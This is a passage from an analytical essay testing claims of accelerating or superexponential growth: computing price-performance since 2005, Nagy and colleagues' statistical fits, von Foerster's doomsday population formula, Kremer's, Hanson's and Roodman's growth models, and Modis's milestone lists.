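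By 2005 Kurzweil had become more cautious. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that in his book of that year he expected 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s, rather than in 2026. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years from the v6e's level, the pace in Epoch's data, it will reach that threshold in about 2038.

### An exponential without a rising rate

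On the curve, price-performance keeps doubling, and each doubling takes less time than the last. By 2023 the curve's doubling time falls to 0.91 years, or about eleven months. The table compares measured doubling times with the curve's average over the same years. The first two rows come from AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*.

| Period | Measure | Measured doubling time (years) | Curve (years) |
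|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-century to 2017 | Computing power per dollar (AI Impacts) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2011–2017 | Cheapest 32-bit hardware (AI Impacts) | 3.0–4.8 | 1.0 |
| 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit, not adjusted for inflation (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2007–2025 | The same GPUs, 16-bit (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2016–2025 | Nvidia's P100 to its GB300, 2025 dollars (Epoch AI) | 1.7 | 0.9 |
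| 2023–2025 | All AI chips sold, 2025 dollars (Epoch AI) | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The claim of continued doubling has held up. Price-performance has kept growing exponentially for some twenty years since clock speeds stalled, which many people who equated progress with faster clocks would not have expected. But the doubling time since about 2010 has been around two years, and no row after the first is close to the curve.

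Epoch's estimate of the doubling time for 2023–2025, which its dashboard *Trends in AI* still gave in November 2026, has a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. That interval is consistent with either a modest speed-up or no change from the 2.1 years that Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* (2023) gave for GPUs used in machine learning, but it excludes Kurzweil's eleven months. Growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's next generation. The estimated rate therefore depends heavily on the dates chosen, and a forecaster who started in mid-2024 would have found Kurzweil's rate.

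The faster growth after 2005 in Kurzweil's own data may be due to a change in numerical precision. The series in his TED talk starts at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939. From then to 2005 the average doubling time was about 1.6 years, very close to the curve's. The 11,200-fold gain from 2005 to 2023 gives a doubling time of 1.3 years, shorter than before but longer than the curve's 1.0. However, the later machines do calculations with shorter numbers. If the 2005 machine used 32-bit numbers and the v5e used 8-bit ones, the change in precision accounts for a factor of four in the gain. Without that factor, the doubling time is again 1.6 years.

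*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* replies that doubling times of two or three years describe only the GPU paradigm, which is levelling off as every paradigm does, and that a successor could put computing back on the super-exponential curve. It predicts a gain of roughly a thousandfold from 2023 to 2030, against tenfold for a plain exponential, and argues that anyone who used a plain exponential in the past hundred years would have forecast too little growth. That fairly describes the twentieth century, but since 2005 the error has been in the other direction. Even a plain exponential that kept the curve's 2005 growth rate would have overshot Kurzweil's own figure for 2023 about fivefold.

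The author also suggested that prices could fall quickly as production grew, even if chips improved more slowly. So far the reverse has happened. Epoch finds that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as well. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, whereas the curve rose about 770-fold. Strong demand has funded better chips, as expected under Kurzweil's fourth premise, but it has also let Nvidia charge more for them.

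A defender could instead cite the falling price of AI performance, but this cannot show that the old trend has sped up. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen five- to tenfold a year for frontier models. That is much faster than the curve, but it combines cheaper chips with better software, and no equivalent measure exists for the machines of 1900 or 1950.

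The two claims lead to very different forecasts for the 2040s. For 2045, the year of Kurzweil's Singularity, the curve gives 2 × 10²⁴ calculations per second for $1,000. If the v6e's price-performance doubled every 1.7 years, it would reach about 2 × 10¹⁸, a millionth as much.

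## Statistical tests for superexponential growth in information technology

In 2002 and 2003, Ilkka Tuomi disputed claims that computing had grown exponentially. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber recount Kurzweil's reply in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi were right, two of Kurzweil's own computers could never have existed: a 1967 machine that cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions a second, and a then-recent $2,000 machine that ran a billion. But two machines give only an average growth rate, which is consistent with steady growth, acceleration or a single jump.

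In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested whether growth in computing, storage and communication was exponential or superexponential.

### Six series of records

The data come from Koh and Magee, whose work on long-run performance measures is also the basis for Amaya and Magee's study of wireless. The data include two measures for each of three functions, and five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. Prices are in 2004 dollars.

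| Function | Performance | Performance for the money | Technologies in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | data per unit of volume | data per dollar | punched cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Communication | kilobits a second | kilobits a second per kilometre per dollar | single cable, coaxial cable, optical cable |
| Computation | million instructions a second | million instructions a second per dollar | mechanical calculators, then computers built from vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

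Nagy and colleagues kept only the record-setting points, so each series is an envelope. The historical data have many gaps, but to build a series of records, researchers need to find only the best machine of each period.

Koh and Magee concluded that all six series were roughly exponential. They fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the data, and Amaya and Magee give the resulting growth rates for information technology as 19% to 37% a year. A straight-line fit assumes that the trend is straight and that the errors (the distances of the points from the line) are independent. Nagy and colleagues checked the errors and found that neither assumption held.

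Records are especially likely to break the second assumption. If one record lies far above the trend, the next has to be higher still, so it will probably lie above the trend too. A method that counts the two points as independent evidence will be too confident in its answer. Nagy and colleagues therefore let the errors at two dates t and t′ be correlated, with a correlation of

exp(−|t − t′|/ρ)

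where ρ is a number of years that the fit estimates from the data. If ρ were 10, records five years apart would have a correlation of 0.61, and records thirty years apart a correlation of 0.05.

This makes the test of acceleration harder to pass, because a long run of correlated errors may now explain a gentle bend in the data. But the errors still need some restriction. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay about long-run economic growth, pointed out that with an unrestricted error term even the Manhattan skyline would fit the data.

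### One formula for three kinds of growth

The curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted is

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the level and the pace. The parameter λ sets the shape. As λ approaches 0, the formula turns into exp(α + βt), a plain exponential. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential and follows a power of time. If λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic.

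Differentiating the formula shows what λ means:

dy/dt = β·y^(1−λ)

This is the feedback equation dW/dt = c·W^p from the discussion of Kurzweil's model, with p = 1 − λ. A λ of −0.05 corresponds to the exponent of 1.05 for which Solow calculated infinite output in about 200 years. Testing whether λ is 0 therefore means testing whether p is 1. The test concerns only the shape of the curve, so a negative λ would not prove that better computers caused the faster growth.

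With a negative λ, y becomes infinite when the expression in the outer brackets reaches zero, which happens at

t* = −(α + 1/λ)/β

The doubling time at any earlier date t is then

0.693 × |λ| × (t* − t)

so it falls along a straight line and reaches zero at t*. Suppose, for example, that λ is −0.1 and t* is 2050. The doubling time is 10.4 years in 1900, 6.9 years in 1950 and 3.5 years in 2000.

### Acceleration in every series

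In all six series, λ was below zero by a statistically significant amount. Nagy and colleagues therefore reject the plain exponential and conclude that doubling times shrank.

The six results are not fully independent, because the two series for each function describe largely the same succession of technologies. Errors in the early calculator data, for instance, could distort both computing series in the same way. It is safer to count the results as three cases, which are still enough to show that the acceleration was not limited to computing.

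Growth did not accelerate in every measure of information technology. Amaya and Magee also tracked spectral efficiency, the number of bits per second a radio system carries for each hertz of spectrum it occupies. It grew by about 15% a year from 1901 to 2009, and a single exponential accounts for 96% of the variation. Over the same century, the growth of wireless speed jumped from 5% to 51% a year. Speed is spectral efficiency multiplied by channel width, so much of the jump presumably came from wider channels, which take up more of a limited radio spectrum. Amaya and Magee fitted a simple exponential and did not run the stricter test, but a bend as sharp as the one in wireless speed would have been hard to miss.

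The fits also give a singularity date for each series, but Nagy and colleagues judge the errors "much too large to enable any meaningful timing". The date is so sensitive to λ that a fit can establish confidently that λ is negative and still leave the date uncertain by a century. By the formula for the doubling time, a series whose doubling time is now D reaches its singularity in D/(0.693 × |λ|) years. With a doubling time of two years, that is 29 years for a λ of −0.1, 58 years for −0.05 and 144 years for −0.02.

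### Comparing four curves

A hyperbola is only one kind of superexponential growth, so Nagy and colleagues compared four curves on each series:

- a plain exponential
- two exponentials that meet at a break, with the date of the break chosen by the fit
- Kurzweil's double exponential
- the hyperbola

Because extra parameters improve the fit automatically, Nagy and colleagues ranked the curves by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter:

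BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data would be under the fitted curve and its error model. A lower score is better. For a series of 20 records, an extra parameter improves the score only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than √20, or about 4.5. The plain exponential has four parameters (two for the line and two for the errors), the hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the two-piece exponential has six.

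Despite its larger penalty, the two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in all six series except communication speed. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four series. But the differences were too small for a clear ranking, and Nagy and colleagues conclude only that the plain exponential does worse than the alternatives. They add that the double exponential might still predict best.

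A separate test also favoured the two-piece exponential over the plain one in all six series. It probably overstates the evidence for a break somewhat, because the fit can place the break anywhere in a century of data and so has many chances to find a date where the slope happens to change. The usual version of the test doesn't correct for this search, a problem the test of λ doesn't have.

### A possible origin for the curve

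The paper's appendix derives the formula from the assumption that a new record requires many separate things, such as a material, a manufacturing method and a circuit design, and becomes possible only when the last of them is ready. Let F(t) be the probability that everything is ready by date t. If the requirements are numerous and fairly independent, a standard theorem about the largest of many random numbers restricts F to one family of distributions, with a shape parameter λ.

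The appendix then assumes that the costs of independent technologies add up, while their probabilities multiply. Only the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so cost must be proportional to −ln F. If two technologies each have an even chance of being ready, each has a cost of 0.69. The chance that both are ready is a quarter, which gives a cost of 1.39, the sum of the two costs. Performance is 1 divided by cost, and substituting the distribution for F gives the curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted.

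The derivation is elegant but does little to explain the acceleration. It permits slowing, exponential and hyperbolic growth, which can be distinguished only by using data. A negative λ also implies a singularity, a date by which every requirement is certain to be ready, but the derivation gives no reason why such a date should exist. The step from probability to cost is also hard to accept, because a technology can be certain to arrive and still be expensive.

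### Nordhaus's single break

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers 253 devices and finds a single break in the growth trend, around the Second World War. It measures speed relative to a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. The total gain over that baseline is a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison.

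Two facts suggest that progress before the war was modest. In a 1909 comparison by the calculator maker Burroughs, a clerk took nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with an adding machine, a sixfold gain. Almost all commercial machines before the war could only add.

Nordhaus rates machines by how fast they add until about 1944 and by broader measures of performance after that, so the method of measurement changes at about the time of the break. This change could shift the whole later series up or down once, but it could hardly account for the jump from a tenfold gain in a century to growth of 55% a year for sixty years.

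*What Next?*, a 1999 lecture by the computer scientist Jim Gray, puts the breaks in growth elsewhere, dividing the history of computing into three exponentials. Performance for the money doubles every seven years in the first, from 1890 to 1960, and every 2.3 years in the second, from 1955 to 1985. Gray's growth rate therefore doesn't change during the war. At the first rate, performance for the money would have grown about 140-fold from 1890 to 1940, far more than Nordhaus estimates for a whole century.

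The studies that disagree draw on overlapping data. AI Impacts notes that Koh and Magee, like Nordhaus, built on Moravec's data, so analyses of the same machines can find one break, two breaks or continuous acceleration. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They let the computer choose the break dates for this reason, and they don't treat those dates as technological revolutions.

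### Similar fits, different forecasts

A century of data may do little to distinguish a break from steady acceleration. As an invented example, suppose performance follows a hyperbola whose doubling time falls from nine years in 1900 to three years in 2000, with a singularity in 2050. Performance then rises about 325,000-fold over the century.

A two-piece exponential that doubles every 7.1 years until 1960 and every 4.1 years afterwards stays within 30% of this hyperbola for the whole century, and so does a suitable double exponential. A few dozen records that scatter by a factor of two would not be enough to distinguish the three curves. The table shows their predictions for the next forty years.

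| Curve | Doubling time in 2000 (years) | Growth 2000–2020 | Growth 2000–2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-piece exponential | 4.1 | 30-fold | 890-fold |
| Double exponential | 3.4 | 100-fold | 31,000-fold |
| Hyperbola | 3.0 | 370-fold | 120 million-fold |

Each curve is flexible enough to match the average slopes of both the early and the late data, so the fits agree. The forecasts differ because only the two-piece exponential holds the slope constant after the last data point.

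The two-piece exponential scores well, but Nagy and colleagues expect it to predict poorly, because a model that allows one unexplained change of trend gives no reason to rule out another. A forecaster who accepts Nordhaus's break therefore cannot tell from the fitted curve whether another is coming.

They also call their own curves simplified descriptions of the past that may not predict the future. All their fits are in-sample, which they say makes them unreliable even with penalties for extra parameters. They suggest that physical limits or the rising cost of chip factories could end the trends.

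A follow-up study by three of the four researchers and a new colleague met a similar difficulty with simpler formulas. MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology* reports that Moore's law, in its general form, under which costs fall exponentially with time, fitted past data as well as Wright's law, under which costs fall as total production grows. The two laws give the same curve if total production grows exponentially, and differ only when the growth rate of production changes. If that rate rose, Wright's law would imply superexponential progress without any change in how engineers learn.

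### The series after 2010

New data can distinguish between the curves much faster than a better analysis of the old data can. In the invented example, the next ten years would bring a 5.5-fold gain if growth follows the two-piece exponential and a 13-fold gain if it follows the hyperbola.

Muehlhauser and Rieber extended some of Koh and Magee's series in 2014, judging the trends from charts rather than fitting new curves. Computing speed per dollar was still growing exponentially, but the price of hard-disk space was no longer falling exponentially. It had done so for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices then rose for a while and stayed fairly flat afterward. Nagy and colleagues' storage series includes magnetic disks, and these prices did not fit a curve that requires ever faster growth, although three years after a disaster is a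 short period for testing one.

Growth in working memory capacity, which is not in those series, had been slowing for longer, and a flood does not explain it. The capacity of memory chips doubled every year and a half for two decades, then every two years from 1998, and then only once between 2006 and 2010. Under superexponential growth, the doubling time would have shortened.

Nordhaus's later figures also show no acceleration in computing. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) puts the average rate of improvement in the cost of computation from 1940 to 2012 at 53% a year, close to the earlier 55% for computer power up to 2001. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, but on Kurzweil's fitted curve the extra eleven years would have raised the average from 51% to 56%. Nordhaus thought that improvement in chips themselves might have slowed in the preceding decade,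 with parallel and cloud computing making up the difference for many uses.

Blok's *Trends in Computing* (2011) tracked computer component prices from the 1990s and was updated until January 2021, by which time the trends showed "a dramatic slowdown". AI chips have done better, but their price-performance has grown at a steady rate rather than accelerating.

At least one forecast based on a break has done well. In 2008 Amaya and Magee extended their post-1979 exponential for wireless speed to predict about 10 billion bits a second by 2015. The Wi-Fi standard 802.11ac, published in 2013, allows at most about 6.9 billion. The forecast was less than 50% too high, over a period when the trend predicted more than tenfold growth.

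## Hyperbolic fits to world population and economic output

A hyperbola fitted to computing or storage records gives a singularity date too uncertain to use. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, fitted one to world population. Their curve becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, with a stated error of only five and a half years. That date passed last month, with the population at about 8.3 billion.

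### The doomsday formula

The logistic curve assumes that crowding slows growth, because members of a population compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans are different because they communicate and can act together against nature. A larger population might then cope better, so they let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N. The result is

N = K / (t0 − t)^k

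They fitted the three constants to 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The fit gave K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t0 = 2026.87, with a typical error of about 7%. Since k is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly the simplest hyperbola.

The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen says the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen also stresses the margin of error, but the formula is still wrong with t0 five and a half years later, because it gives more than 30 billion people for last month.

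Cohen's other criticism is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing smaller families. The formula does leave this out, but the paper addresses it at the end by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social control that would hold the average family to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues from this proposal that von Foerster never expected the doomsday to happen.

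### When growth left the curve

The table compares the formula with actual population, using the figures in Kremer's study (below) up to 1990 and United Nations estimates after that. Each growth rate is the average over the following ten years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
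| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | – | – |

The formula predicted the number of people well for over thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of its prediction in 1994, halfway to the date. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also says the formula did not fail until the 1990s.

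But the growth rate had peaked in 1968 and fell below the formula's rate during the 1970s. Population stayed ahead of the formula for another two decades only because it had built up a lead. The title of Stuart Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", was accurate, but by then the formula required growth of 2.5% a year and actual growth was about 1.8%. Testing a claim of acceleration therefore requires checking the growth rate as well as the level.

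Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the hyperbola to population data from 10,000 BC to 2023. On a plot of 1/N against time, where N is population, a hyperbola is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. From about 1700 to 2000, the data follow a line that would reach zero in 2030, but they then bend away from it. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030.

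That forecast already looks wrong. Population was 8.06 billion in mid-2023, according to Yakovenko's own data. Growing by about 70 million people a year, it passed the predicted maximum around the start of 2026. The formula is also symmetrical, so it predicts that population will fall back to 5.8 billion by 2062. The symmetry comes from a mathematical device that physicists use to keep curves from crossing zero, and has no basis in birth rates. The United Nations projected in 2024 that population will peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion.

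### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's group assumed that larger populations grow faster without giving an economic reason. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied one. Inventing something costs the same however many people go on to use it, and a larger population contains more potential inventors. If each person has the same chance of a useful idea, the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to population, p:

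growth rate of A = g·p

where g measures how inventive each person is. Kremer then adds Thomas Malthus's assumption that population expands until income per person is back at subsistence. Land is fixed, so output is A·p^α, with α below 1, and extra people produce less and less. Population can then grow only as technology improves:

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α) = g·p / (1 − α)

This is the feedback equation from Kurzweil's model with an exponent of 2, and its solution is a hyperbola.

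Kremer tested the equation on population estimates going back a million years. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people, and near zero when the population was near zero, as the model predicts. Anything else that sped up over the same period could produce the same fit, so it does not show that larger populations produced more ideas.

A second test compares regions that had no contact with one another. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have been more advanced by 1500, and they were. The Old World led, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia with its hunter-gatherers, and then Tasmania, whose people lacked even the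 boomerang and bone tools. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so the chance of this order arising at random is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island.

The result is suggestive, but a larger landmass has advantages besides more people, such as more species of plants and animals to domesticate, which would give the same ranking. The model also predicts the ranking better than the population densities. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's density of 4.85 people per square kilometre in 1500, it predicted 0.056 for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated 0.36. Matching the Old World also took a feedback about six times as strong as the one in the million-year data. Kremer suggests several reasons for the mismatch, including poor estimates of the starting population.

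### How falling birth rates break the loop

Kremer's model also explains why the acceleration of population growth had to end. Technology improves faster as the population grows, until the population can no longer keep up and income rises above subsistence. At low incomes, a rise in income lets more children survive, but at high incomes parents have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and education costs more. Further improvements in technology then raise incomes instead of speeding up population growth.

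People still produce ideas after the break. In the simple version of the model, if population levels off, technology keeps improving at a constant rate, so growth becomes exponential instead of hyperbolic. If population shrinks, so does the number of inventors.

Kremer had data up to 1990, and his preferred statistical test found little evidence of a break in 1970. He still judged, correctly, that the slowdown differed from earlier ones, because his theory attributed it to rising income rather than war or plague.

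### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson modelled growth as speeding up in a few jumps rather than continuously. He used estimates of world product, the total value of everything people produce, over two million years. His preferred model has three successive exponentials, and he adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

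| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold |

The late date for industry reflects a very gradual transition, during which the economy grows more slowly than the new mode eventually allows.

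Hanson estimates the speed of a next mode by assuming that it will be faster than industry by one of the same three factors. Dividing 6.3 years by 140, 150 or 250 gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

To date the next transition, he assumes that industry will last for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. Farming dominated for about 6,900 years, or 7.6 doublings. At 6.3 years each, that many doublings would take industry 48 years, putting the transition in about 2067. Using foraging's 8.9 doublings gives about 2075, and using brain growth's 16 gives about 2120. A later restatement, Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, predicts the change within a century or so and a doubling time of a month or less.

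These estimates rest on two transitions in human history, or three if brain growth is included, and they depend on which features of those transitions are treated as similar. Hanson also measured how much each growth mode had added to world product, and by that measure the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A rival model with four exponentials fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. It allows the next doubling time to be anything from about 18 days to four years.

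Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900. World product grew 37-fold over the next century. The four-exponential model predicted 35-fold growth. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold, because it put the transition to industry about forty years too late.

Later data also fit the preferred model poorly. Its constants imply that world product would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, as the economy moved towards a 6.3-year doubling time, but it only doubled.

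### Roodman's random histories

In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to a model of continuous acceleration but added random shocks. Apart from these shocks, the growth rate of world product y is proportional to y^B. The effects of a shock persist, so a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Any B above zero leads to a singularity. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, which means that doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

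Roodman then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In those starting from 10,000 BC, the median year in which output reached infinity was 1527. In those starting from actual output in 2019, it was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. He had hoped that randomness would make a singularity merely possible, but in the model it was almost certain.

That range depends on the model being right, and Roodman found a flaw when he tested it. He fitted the model to the data before each date and compared its predictions with the output that followed. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, and the four most recent values, all since 1990, were low. Truly random shocks would not cluster like this. The nineteenth century looks like a break with the past, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

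The years since 2019 seem to continue that pattern. The hyperbola through Roodman's data, which reaches $500 trillion in 2037, gives about $130 trillion for 2026. If world product has grown by about 3% a year since 2019, it is near $90 trillion.

This kind of growth can continue despite falling birth rates, because output can rise through income as well as population. Roodman demonstrates this with a standard economic model in which doubling the number of workers, their skills and their machines doubles output, and doubling technology as well quadruples it. That leaves four times as much to reinvest, so the next round of growth is faster. Economists usually avoid this outcome by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of how much a society spends on it. When Roodman let societies invest output in technology too, output usually exploded. When he added natural resources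 that production uses up, output exploded and then collapsed.

He therefore treats the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable and could boom or crash. He names artificial intelligence as the most plausible cause of another explosion.

### The quality of ancient data

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all rely on estimates of ancient population. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He finds that the better-grounded datasets are weakly inconsistent with hyperbolic growth. He agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition fits the data at least as well as hyperbolic growth does, and gives less reason to expect another acceleration.

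Kremer's appendix shows that the choice of source can determine whether population growth appears to have accelerated before 1500. His main source gives 170 million people in AD 1, while the midpoint of another historian's range is 300 million. With the first figure, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years from then until 1500, so growth accelerated. With the second historian's figures for AD 1 and 1500, and the same starting point in 10,000 BC, the doubling time lengthened from about 1,600 years to 1,960, so growth slowed.

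Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that the early figures are too noisy to use, but replied that discarding them removes evidence on both sides. Growth clearly accelerated in the remaining period, since 1500, and three exponentials fit that period badly. He added that the three exponentials have more adjustable parameters, and that the idea of distinct revolutions comes from the kind of guesswork Garfinkel distrusts. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* also describes the past data as a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit with accelerating growth.

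Christiano is right about the recent centuries, but they contain only one large acceleration, so they cannot show whether it belongs to a pattern thousands of years long. Yakovenko's fit doesn't support the longer pattern either. It confirms a hyperbola only after about 1700, when the 1/N line became roughly four times as steep, and its earlier data share the weaknesses that Garfinkel describes.

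Roodman, in a comment on Garfinkel's essay, objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1, Kremer's value, and not whether it is above zero. But he accepted that growth may well come in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. He added that episodic growth does not rule out a singularity. If each of Hanson's modes lasts a similar number of doublings and is over a hundred times faster than the one before, a mode that doubles the economy in weeks would give way within months to one that doubles it in hours, and the whole series would fit into a finite time.

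Hanson does not take his argument that far, because he expects physical limits to stop growth within a few decades of the next transition. Garfinkel doubts that the earlier modes were clean exponentials. If growth was not hyperbolic, he thinks growth in each era was most likely irregular, with a rough upper limit on how fast economies could grow. In that case, the doubling times Hanson extrapolates from are only averages over very uneven periods.

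## Lists of milestones and the choice of data points

Kurzweil's evidence of acceleration over billions of years consists only of dates, whereas estimates of ancient population, though rough, are at least counts. His milestone charts plot each event's age on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. One chart runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. Another runs from the Milky Way to the Internet and uses a list that Modis had compiled.

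In Modis's list the Renaissance comes 539 years before 2000 and the Industrial Revolution 225 years before, so the Renaissance appears at 539 across and 314 up. The first multicellular life appears at 1 billion across and 570 million up. All the points lie close to a straight line on which the gap after each event is a fixed fraction of the event's age:

gap = k × age

For Modis's list, k is about one half. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) takes such charts to show that technological evolution grew smoothly out of biological evolution and that both accelerated.

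Kurzweil was replying to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had cited a version of the chart extended by the journalist Kevin Drum. He objected that nobody can validly extend a straight line along a logarithmic time axis. Such an axis never reaches an age of zero, so it has no room for the future. He wrote that the charts' only point was that paradigm shifts had accelerated. If so, the charts cannot support a date for the Singularity. Even the acceleration is open to doubt, because it depends on how people choose the events.

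### How thirteen lists became one

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) gathered 302 dates from thirteen lists, the last of which was his own. The sources included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's *Cosmic Calendar*, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. Paul Boyer, a biochemist and Nobel laureate, sent 25 events without dates, and Modis supplied the dates.

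He then sorted the dates into bins that were wider for older dates, choosing the widths so that each bin held one cluster. The centre of each cluster became the date of one of 28 "canonical" milestones. This can make the dates look odd. For example, the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal life, is dated to 430 million years ago because it shares a cluster with the first trees and reptiles, although the source lists put it at 500 million years ago or more.

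To turn dates into a quantity, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all 28 were equally important. The complexity that milestone i adds is then

ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the common importance and ΔT is the gap before the next milestone. A milestone followed by a gap of 50 years counts for twice as much complexity as one followed by a gap of 100.

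### A straight line from evenly spread memories

Suppose people are asked to list the great turning points of history, and they name a few from recent decades, a few from recent centuries and a few from recent millennia. These events will be spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of age. In the simplest case, each event is half as old as the one before. The table shows two such lists, one drawn up in 1900 and the other in 2000.

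| Age of event (years) | Gap to next event (years) | Date in the list of 1900 | Date in the list of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1,600 | 1300 BC | 1200 BC |
| 1,600 | 800 | AD 300 | AD 400 |
| 800 | 400 | 1100 | 1200 |
| 400 | 200 | 1500 | 1600 |
| 200 | 100 | 1700 | 1800 |
| 100 | 50 | 1800 | 1900 |
| 50 | 25 | 1850 | 1950 |

Both lists give the same perfectly straight line on Kurzweil's axes. If the gaps between events keep halving, infinitely many events fit into the 50 years after the last row, so the first list reaches its climax in 1900 and the second in 2000. Each date is just the year in which someone drew up the list, so neither is evidence about history.

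Cutting a modern list off at 1900 would not fairly test this effect, because the list already leaves out many nineteenth-century events that a Victorian would have included.

Jaron Lanier (2000), a computer scientist who grew up in the 1960s, recalls in *Postscript Re* a widespread feeling then that moral progress was accelerating. The milestones on a graph of that progress would have been American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. Nobody drew such a graph at the time, but Lanier thinks it would have pointed to a singularity in about 1969.

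A real acceleration towards the present would also produce a straight line, so the artefact does not rule one out, but it makes the line poor evidence of acceleration.

### Memory, merging, copying and weight

Modis himself has pointed out that memory favours recent events. In an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, he wondered whether the crowding of milestones was only a matter of perception. Someone had told him to add Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he asked whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, answers that people remember the most important events. He adds that his forecasts depend mainly on milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent for any to have been forgotten.

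That answers the charge of forgetting fairly well, but it does not address how finely people divide the recent past. In the 2002 data, only Sagan's list and Modis's own covered the twentieth century, and Sagan's last entry was a single one for all of modern science and technology. The most recent dates, which matter most to any forecast, therefore came largely from Modis.

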